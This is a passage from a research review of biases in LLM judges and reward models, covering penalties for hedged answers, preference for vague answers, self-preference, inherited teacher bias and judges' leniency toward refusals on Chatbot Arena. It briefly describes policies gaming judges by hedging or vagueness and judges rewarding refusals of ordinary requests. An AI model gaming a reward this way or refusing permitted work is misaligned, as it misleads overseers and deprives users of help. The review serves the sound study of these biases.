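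A further experiment suggests that the penalty is separate from the models' knowledge. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted each answer's component along that direction before computing its score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $p$ the hedging direction, scaled to length one. The average penalty fell to around zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the models mostly preferred plain answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. They had some information about which questions were hard for them, and the blanket dislike of markers had been hiding it.

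*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier reward model, which gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with phrases of certainty, and −1.86 to statements with uncertainty markers. In the human preference data it examined, annotators showed no preference for expressions of certainty but tended to disfavor expressions of doubt. EMBER's nine graders, by contrast, ignored markers. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. A grader with the answer key can check the content, while someone choosing the better of two replies without a key may take "I'm not sure" as a reason to trust a reply less.

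Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured whether 13 models use uncertainty markers consistently. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. For each marker, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it in each of 11 datasets. The average for a phrase such as "I think" changed from one kind of task to another, and different phrases had much the same average. For most models, the ranking of markers by confidence was fairly stable across tasks only when the researchers counted the absence of any marker as a marker too.

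The presence of an uncertainty marker in a model's own writing is some evidence of its confidence, but the choice of phrase is little evidence. A judge without an answer key could reasonably treat a marker as weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The controlled tests remove that link by adding markers to right and wrong answers alike, and they count any response to the marker as bias. The penalties they measure may therefore overstate the harm a judge does with natural answers. Even so, a judge that prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one three times in four gives the marker far more weight than weak evidence justifies.

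### Longer, open-ended answers

Evidence on longer answers is thinner. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote answers to 100 job-interview questions and had GPT-4o produce hedged versions with the same content. The hedges were meant to sound like a speaking style rather than a lack of knowledge. Seven language models scored the answers one at a time on a five-point rubric, with no reference answer. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276.

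The abstract reports a 25.6% penalty for hedged answers, but the two averages imply that they scored about 20% lower than confident answers. The 25.6% figure is close to how much higher the confident answers scored than the hedged ones. All seven models gave hedged answers lower scores, and they also recommended fewer of the hedging candidates for the next round.

The models' explanations rarely cited hedging as a problem. Kharchenko and colleagues read the explanations that six of the models gave for their hiring decisions, and found complaints about missing detail for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the two versions were meant to contain the same detail. A model may therefore mark an interview down for its tone but cite its content as the reason, so reading a judge's explanations is an unreliable way to catch this bias.

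Interviews are a special case because many employers do treat confidence as a qualification. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether a model's penalty for uncertainty markers is its own bias or an accurate imitation of how people hire. It does show that the penalty occurs beyond one-line facts, when a model scores whole paragraphs one at a time without an answer key.

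### Broad answers that commit to little

Vagueness, unlike hedging, has no explicit marker such as "I'm not sure" for judges to react to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, along with length, list formatting, jargon and agreement with the user. Their vagueness test used 100 research questions about natural language processing, 78 of them written by people. They chose science because it calls for precise answers, so preferring a vague one would be a clear fault.

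A language model that rewrites an answer to make it vaguer may also change its tone or correct its grammar. To cancel such side effects, the study had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. GPT-4o first turned the original into a vague version that touched on many aspects without detail. It then rewrote that version into a precise one of about the same length that went deeper into the most relevant aspect. The judges compared only these two rewrites, so both answers showed the effects of GPT-4o's rewriting.

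The study reports two measures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge or reward model prefers the version with more of the feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0)$$

where $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the vague version minus the score of the precise one in pair $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which that choice differs from the majority choice of three people:

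$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0) - \mathbb{1}(\text{people prefer the vague version}_i)\right|$$

Skew should match the rate at which people choose the same version, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration should be zero, and choosing by coin toss would score about 50%.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs on average. Their miscalibration was above 50%, meaning they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The study also prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as pairwise judges, asking only which response was better. These judges also chose vague answers more often than people did, and they differed from people most on vagueness and length.

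The human labels for vagueness came from only three people. Crowd workers rated the other four features, but the research questions needed expertise, so three of the study's authors labelled the 100 vagueness pairs. They agreed with one another 85.7% of the time, more than the crowd workers did on any other feature. But they knew what the study was testing, and a deliberately vague answer is easy to recognise. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on any single rate is roughly ten percentage points either way.

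"Vagueness" may also be too simple a name for what the rewriting did. In the study's example, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The precise version describes neural methods in some depth, while the vague one reads like a survey, with labeled points on goals, data, techniques, evaluation, applications and future directions, followed by a summary. Judges and reward models may have rewarded its coverage and list-like layout as much as its lack of commitment, since the same reward models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs. Some readers asking this question might also want the survey.

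The study correlated the amount of each of the five features with the choices that people and a reward model made on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the features, and +0.36 for the reward model, which clearly favored them. These averages combine features that behave differently, so they don't measure vagueness alone.

Bharadwaj and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. The same comparison for jargon gave 54.4%. A reward model could learn a consistent preference from such tendencies. For vagueness, they conjecture instead that annotators penalize broad statements less because they are harder to prove wrong.

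### Training a reward model to mark vagueness down

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on counterfactual examples. They took preference pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They used 1,000 such pairs for vagueness and did the same for the other features with 500 to 1,000 pairs each.

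Average miscalibration over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Vagueness improved most, with miscalibration falling by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0) and skew by 29.8 points. Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by about four points for both lists and agreement with the user, all within the margin of error.

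The examples always add the feature to an answer that people had already rejected, so they teach the model that the feature is bad, but never that it is sometimes appropriate. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for lists and agreement to this overcorrection. The test pairs for vagueness also came from the same rewriting instruction as the training pairs, so some of the improvement may reflect the reward model learning GPT-4o's particular way of being vague. A policy trained with that reward model could still learn to be vague in other ways.

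### Whether the findings conflict

The studies differ in their tasks, their judging formats, the features they test and whether the judge has a reference answer. Any of these differences could explain why judges penalize cautious answers in some tests and favor them in others.

| Test | Feature | Reference answer | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, questions | Uncertainty markers | Yes | Pointwise | Correct answers lose 3 to 47 points |
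| EMBER, instructions | Uncertainty markers | No | Pairwise | Correct answers lose 5 to 30 points |
| Datta and Baitalik | Uncertainty markers | Yes | Pointwise | No penalty |
| Datta and Baitalik | Uncertainty markers | Yes | Pairwise | Plain answer wins nearly every pair of correct answers |
| *One Bias After Another* | Uncertainty markers | No | Reward model | Correct answers lose 9 to 31 points |
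| Kharchenko and colleagues | Uncertainty markers | No | Pointwise | Hedged answers score 0.67 lower out of 5 |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Vagueness | No | Pairwise and reward model | Vague answers win more often than people think they should |

The presence of a reference answer can't explain why judges penalise uncertainty markers but overrate vague answers, because they penalise markers with and without one. Format and task affect the size of the penalty, which fell to nothing in one case, but no test found a general preference for markers. The best remaining explanation is the feature tested, markers or vagueness, because it is the only column in which the vagueness test differs from all the others. However, no study has tested both features with the same judges and questions. The closest evidence comes from GPT-4o, which penalised markers in EMBER and was one of the three judges that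 overrated vague answers.

On this reading, both findings arise because judges respond to how confident an answer sounds and how much ground it covers. "I think the gas is chlorine" loses because it sounds unsure, even though it is specific. "Some combinations irritate the skin, some harm surfaces" never names the gas, but it wins because it sounds sure and covers a lot. A policy trained on such judgments would have an incentive to remove uncertainty markers and make its claims vaguer. Users might well describe the result as hedging, but counting phrases like "I'm not sure" would miss it.

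Hedging could still pay under a judge that checks an answer claim by claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write captions, compares the claims in different captions and rewards the model accordingly. Its designers worried that a model might game the judge by hedging systematically, presumably because a judge is less likely to count "possibly a dog" as an error than "a dog". They multiply the reward by a penalty:

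$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of uncertain phrases in the caption and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed, which grows with the caption's length. One excess hedge lowers the reward by about 10%, and five lower it by about 39%. The existence of this safeguard is weaker evidence than a measurement of how often hedging raises the reward. But checklist rewards also judge an answer item by item, and a checklist that deducts points for false statements might give models the same incentive to hedge.

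None of these tests covered medical, legal or personal advice, where caution matters most, and none used a judge released in 2026. Nearly all the tests of uncertainty markers used questions with one settled answer, where a marker adds nothing if the answer is right. But when someone describes a headache to a chatbot, "this could be a migraine" is more accurate than "this is a migraine", and a judge that preferred the second reply would be penalising the more accurate one.

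## Tests of whether judges prefer their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above others of equal quality. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may actually be better. When GPT-4 prefers its own answer to one from a small open model, it is usually right, because its answers are usually better. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers therefore doesn't distinguish a biased judge from an accurate one that writes well.

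In training, a judge usually compares two answers from the policy, neither of which the judge wrote. Self-preference therefore matters mainly if the judge also favors answers that resemble its own. If it does, the policy learns to write like the judge and picks up any habits of caution the judge has.

### Recognising its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each article also came with a human-written summary. A model then saw two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and chose the better one. In a separate test, it had to identify which of the two it had written.

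All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so its evidence of bias comes from comparing the judges with one another. For example, GPT-4 might give its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If both judged the same quality accurately, the two figures would add up to 100%. The measured scores added up to more than 100%, so on some articles both models favoured their own summaries, and at least one was wrong. The sum isn't enough to tell which one, or how often. Panickssery and colleagues name the missing control for true quality as a limitation.

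GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and the two weaker models did better than chance overall. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear. It also held when the researchers trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other.

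The researchers tested some of the possible explanations for this correlation. If fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, a stronger preference for it would be reasonable, but judges chose the fine-tuned models' summaries over the original models' only 46% of the time on average, after runs that had ruined the writing were excluded. To check whether fine-tuning of any kind might have disturbed the verdicts, the researchers also trained versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and these versions fit the same trend line.

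That last result suggests that the link between recognition and preference doesn't depend on training for recognition, but a plain feature such as length could still drive both. Panickssery and colleagues reply that if a model recognises itself by its verbosity, then verbosity is part of the explanation, not an alternative to it. This is fair as an account of recognition, but a developer who wants to know what a judge will reward still needs to know which feature is responsible.

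The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, whoever had written it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. Answers in training carry no labels, so a judge would have to infer authorship from the text.

### Predictable text

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find predictable, and that a model's own text is especially predictable to it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

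$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th word after reading the words before it, and $N$ is the number of words. (Models work with word fragments, but the calculation is the same.) Suppose a model gives the four words of "Mixing them releases chlorine" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying the inverses gives 256, whose fourth root is 4, so the sentence's perplexity is 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. "Together they yield chlorine" makes the same claim, but if its words have probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/16, its perplexity is 16. On this account, the judge would lean towards the first sentence even if another model had written it.

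Wataoka and colleagues tested whether predictability explains judges' preference for their own writing. They used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between two models' answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge, and compared how often the judge and the voters chose each answer. Most of the six open models they tested chose the more predictable answer more often, and four did so more strongly than people. At a given difference in perplexity, most models favoured their own answers about as much as other models' answers, which suggests that the preference came from predictability rather than authorship.

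The study couldn't test whether perplexity explains GPT-4's self-preference, the largest it found, because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to compute GPT-4's perplexity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same excess sensitivity to perplexity, though only on answers that other models had written. The comparison also didn't hold length or quality fixed, so judges may be responding to some other trait that predictable answers tend to have.

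As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with voters in 94.5% of cases where they had chosen its own answer and 42.5% of cases where they had chosen the other one. Its self-preference score is the difference between these rates, 0.520, where zero would mean no bias.

An unbiased judge can score far above zero on this measure if its own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90% of pairs and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. Voters would then choose against GPT-4 in 18% of pairs, and half of those votes would be mistaken. A perfect judge would agree with nearly 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only half of the votes against it, and the difference gives a score of 0.49. In the real data, voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs with a winner, so much of the 0.520 score could come from voters' mistakes combined with GPT-4's high win rate.

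A judge may prefer its own writing because it recognises the text or because it finds the text predictable. These explanations overlap, since a model may recognise its own text by how predictable it is. Swapping the labels on summaries doesn't change how predictable they are, so predictability can't explain GPT-4's response to swapped labels on XSUM. For unlabelled answers, predictability is the simpler explanation. It also has wider consequences for training, because it applies to any text that resembles the judge's.

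### Backing a wrong answer

Questions with checkable answers remove the need for voters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The analysis used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and it split self-preference into two quantities:

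$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own correct answer}}{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs where only the other answer is correct}}$$

A judge's legitimate share and harmful rate can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge is right in 95 of 100 pairs and wrong in five. If it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the five it gets wrong, its legitimate share is 95 of 99, or 96%, and its harmful rate is four of five, or 80%.

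This is close to what happened with Qwen 2.5 72B, the strongest of the 11 models on mathematics, where its legitimate share was 97% and its harmful rate was 86%. Stronger models generally judged more accurately, and when they picked themselves they were more often right. On mathematics and factual knowledge, they were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, but this trend was weaker on programming. The harmful rates of strong models are based on few cases, because a strong model seldom fails a question that a weak one answers correctly. Qwen 2.5 72B's 86% is the average of seven percentages, one for each rival, and five of them are exactly 100%.

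Chen and colleagues then let the judges reason before giving a verdict. The table shows the harmful rate on mathematics.

| Judge | Verdict only | Step-by-step reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

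Reasoning lowered the rate for every judge, sometimes by more than half. The last column comes from different models, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1. They wrote their own answers and made different mistakes, so the column doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. The gains were smaller on factual questions, where working through the problem again can't supply a fact the model lacks.

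A judge can also have a high harmful rate without preferring its own writing. A model that makes a mistake while answering a question may make the same mistake while grading it, and would then favor that wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

### Someone else's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation directly. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to that rival. The judge now had no answer of its own to prefer. The bias is the difference between the two cases:

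$$\Delta s = s(\text{own answer against rival}) - s(\text{third model's answer against rival})$$

where $s$ is the probability the judge gives to the first answer being better. The study reran four earlier sets of experiments with this control, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, on nine datasets and 16 models.

| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Surplus over a third model's worse answer |
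|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Programming | 15.3% | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This excess was clearest in the larger Qwen models and on factual questions. The findings were much the same when the substitutes were limited to answers that made the same mistake as the judge.

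The 10.4% figure understates the preference that remains after the control. A judge that guessed on every question it had got wrong would pick its own answer 50% of the time, and the control rightly removes that effect. Qwen 2.5 72B still favors its own wrong answer over someone else's by 20 points, though this rests on only 20 wrong answers. An advantage of that size would decide many close comparisons.

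GPT-4's negative result on summaries may not overturn the finding of Panickssery and colleagues, because the control is weaker there. Summaries have no answer key, so GPT-5 judged which ones were worse. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from three newer models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. Two summaries can both be judged worse than a third without being equally good, so GPT-4 may have been right to favour the newer models' summaries.

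Reasoning was less helpful under this control. For Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics, the surplus rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to +18.4 with it, and for Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from +9.4 to +18.9. The surplus for Llama 3.1 8B stayed below zero. The comparison is rough because the two conditions covered very different numbers of questions (29 and 148 for Qwen 2.5 7B), but a developer can't assume that asking a judge to reason will remove self-preference. Reasoning may help a judge find errors, as it did with padded answers, without making it neutral between its own errors and those of others.

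### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers of equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with other models' answers that counted as equal, seeing each pair in both orders.

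A judge's raw rate is the share of these pairs in which it picks its own answer both times. For the baseline, the researchers take pairs of equal answers by two other models, name one of the two as the target, and count how often the judge picks it both times. The self-preference score is the raw rate minus the baseline.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
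| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Llama 3.2 3B scored near zero because it almost never picked the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, so it had hardly any stable preferences to measure. The spread among the other models shows that self-preference is not a general property of language-model judges, and that capable models can favour either their own answers or those of other models.

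Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers or a certain style, although they argue that it does. Every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge likes one answer's style, that preference counts for the target once and against it once. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, and it can't exceed 50%. Subtracting it corrects only for inconsistent verdicts.

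A judge that likes lists would get a positive score if its own answers had more lists than others of equal quality, and a negative score if they had fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result may mean that it penalizes its own writing as such, or that it prefers some feature its own answers have less of. This ambiguity matters less for training than for measuring bias, because a policy learns from the judge's preferences whatever their source.

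The equal pairs are also only roughly equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines equality. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable agreement, since the researchers deliberately chose close cases for this test, but some of the "equal" pairs contain a better answer.

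To reduce the bias, the study had judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five decided the verdict. This was meant to help because a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than five specific comparisons. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% among the models with a marked bias. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat's score at about 0.21.

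### How a judge inherits another model's taste

Many developers fine-tune a small open model on a large commercial model's verdicts and use it as the judge during training, which is cheaper and gives them more control than using the large model itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the small judge also learns to favor the large model's answers, which they call teacher preference bias.

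They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations for a set of answer pairs, and a second copy on GPT-3.5's verdicts and explanations for the same pairs. To test for bias, they used pairs in which GPT-4 had followed instructions to write a worse answer, by going off topic or including errors, and another model had written the better one. The table gives accuracy on those pairs and on ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. The last two rows show results with a remedy described below.

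| Verdicts used to train Mistral 7B | Pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse | Chatbot Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4, corrected with Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.3% | 60.8% |

The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts did better on the Arena pairs than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, but worse wherever GPT-4 had written the bad answer. Choosing the judge that agreed more with human votes would again mean choosing the more biased one. Scores were low across the column partly because the test's bad answers were designed to deceive, and even the untrained model scored below chance. The evidence for inherited bias is the difference between the two trained judges.

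A judge learns the bias from the explanations it is trained on as well as the verdicts. When Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's explanations still scored lower on the bias test than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, 18.0% against 23.0%. In the examples they read, GPT-4 praised features common in its own answers, such as informativeness, citations and depth of reasoning. The small judge rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that were off topic.

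Their remedy uses a second, cheaper model, the assistant, that doesn't share GPT-4's preferences. The assistant judges the same pairs, and the researchers use DPO to train a model on the pairs where the assistant and GPT-4 agree. They estimate the difference in quality between two answers from how strongly this model favours one over the other, and discard pairs where the difference is small. Next, the assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to take them into account. The researchers then train Mistral 7B on the corrected data.

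Accuracy on the bias test rose from 18.2% to 39.1% with GPT-3.5 as the assistant. Correcting only the explanations gave 33.5% and filtering only the verdicts gave 27.4%, so more of the bias came from the explanations. The gain depends heavily on the margin for discarding pairs. Two other settings gave 27.7% and 23.9%, both below the untrained model. Training on Qwen's verdicts alone gave 36.0%, nearly as good on this test as the full remedy with Qwen as the assistant, though the resulting model agreed somewhat less with Arena voters. GPT-4 was the only teacher Liu and colleagues tested for this bias.

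### Leakage between related models

A judge can also be related to the policy it trains, either because one company built both from the same data or because the policy first learned from answers the judge had written. The writing of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, is probably predictable to a Qwen judge, since both learned from a Qwen model's answers. If judges favour predictable text, they should favour a related policy over an unrelated one of equal quality. Yang and colleagues mention "preference leakage", a judge's bias towards particular families of models.

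None of the studies in this section measured leakage from a judge to a policy. The nearest evidence comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who repeated their analysis without substitute answers from the judge's own model family. If a judge favoured wrong answers from its family as it favoured its own, removing them should have increased its surplus, but the results barely changed. That counts against strong favouritism between models from one company, but a policy trained on a judge's answers may resemble the judge more closely than another model from the same company does. Chen and colleagues leave preference within model families to future work.

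The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model being judged, or several judges. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a panel give less weight to any judge that assigns a high probability to the particular answer being scored. They didn't test this, and it would require each judge's probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide.

### What familiarity predicts about caveats

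A judge that favours familiar text will favour caveats only if its own writing contains many of them. Wataoka and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. A user asked for a list of "the blue items" without saying where they were. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the user's surroundings, then listed ten common blue objects and offered to be more precise. GPT-3.5 only listed ten objects. The human voter and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the direct list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer. This is a single example, and GPT-4's answer was also longer, so the disclaimer may not have decided the verdict. But in the cases they read, Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4's self-preference often depended on style, including whether an answer stated its premises first.

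Familiarity may also explain part of the penalty for uncertainty markers in the controlled tests. Inserting a marker probably makes an answer less predictable, so a judge that favours predictable text would score it lower even without a bias against hedging. The tests didn't measure perplexity, so they can't separate a bias against hedging from a bias against unusual wording.

If this account is right, judges have no common bias for or against caution. Training with a judge would make a policy write more like that judge, with more disclaimers if the judge writes many and fewer if it writes few. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 passed on to its students a preference for rich, detailed answers, and the researchers don't list caveats among the features GPT-4 praised.

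None of the six studies described here tested the prediction that the judges that hedge most also reward hedging most. To test it, researchers would count the disclaimers and uncertainty markers in each judge's own answers, then measure how strongly the judge prefers the hedged answer in pairs that differ only in those features. The twenty models that Yang and colleagues tested have already answered the same 100 requests, so the counting would need no new answers.

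## Judges compared with people's votes and behaviour

Controlled edits isolate one feature, but the edited answers are artificial. Real answers show caution as chat models express it, and they respond to requests that people typed, including sensitive ones that the controlled tests left out. However, it is harder to isolate the effect of caution in real answers. Models tend to add warnings when answering risky questions, and two real answers to the same question usually differ in length, accuracy and tone as well as in caution. Comparing judges with people on such answers can reveal a disagreement, but its cause is harder to establish.

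### Refusals and disclaimers on Chatbot Arena

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) uses 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two unnamed models' answers or call a tie. It excludes the longer conversations in the original set of 57,477 because users in them may change their aims or try to talk a model out of refusing.

For an earlier study, Pasch sorted 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small classifier to reproduce the sorting, which it did with 88% accuracy. It assigns each answer to one of five groups: ordinary answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical disclaimers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs as the users, with ties allowed, using the prompt format that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons won, lost and tied.

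| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.6% | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

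GPT-4o and Llama both penalised ethical refusals as judges, but less than users did. These refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users voted, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. They lost half of their comparisons under GPT-4o and 58% under Llama, and under both judges they won far less often than ordinary answers.

Ties explain part of the gap. Users called a tie in 41% of the comparisons that involved an ethical refusal, and the judges did so in 19% and 15%. When both models refuse, a user has good reason to call a tie, but a judge that picks one of them gives a refusal a win. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of the comparisons judged by users, 38% of those judged by GPT-4o and 32% of those judged by Llama. Technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27% respectively, so most of the judges' leniency applies to ethical refusals.

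Pasch also ran a regression to estimate how refusals affect an answer's chance of winning, holding constant the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt, and whether the rival answer was a refusal or carried a disclaimer. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points respectively. The penalty for ethical refusals was larger than for technical ones with users, but smaller with both judges.

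Pasch calls the judges' leniency a moderation bias. He suggests that because developers train models to decline harmful requests, a model acting as judge treats an ethical refusal as good behaviour. He didn't test this, since he had no access to the judges' training.

Familiar wording is another possible explanation, given the evidence that judges favour predictable text, but it fits GPT-4o poorly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted models' refusals by the reason they gave. Across all the models, 70% of refusals cited ethics and 23% were bare, meaning they gave no reason. For GPT-4o, 92% were bare, so it does not usually explain its ethical grounds when it refuses. Pasch's scheme also has no category for bare refusals, so his classifier had to file them under another heading.

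The five groups miss another kind of caution. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, describes "partial compliance", in which a model gives general information that the user can't act on, without saying that it is declining. These answers are much like the vague answers in the controlled tests. Pasch's classifier detects explicit signs of a boundary, so it would probably count partial compliance as an ordinary answer.

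### How much length offsets a disclaimer

Neither judge treated ethical disclaimers as leniently as ethical refusals. With length held constant, an ethical disclaimer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 4.9 percentage points with GPT-4o, 6.3 with users and 10.6 with Llama. The difference between GPT-4o and users is within the margin of error.

Answers with ethical disclaimers had a slightly higher raw win rate with users than ordinary answers, at 38% against 36%. The penalty for disclaimers appears only in the regression. Answers with disclaimers may have been longer or may often have been compared with outright refusals, and either would raise their raw win rate.

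Since judges and users reward length but mark down disclaimers, the regression can be used to calculate how much extra length would cancel a disclaimer's cost. In simplified form, it is

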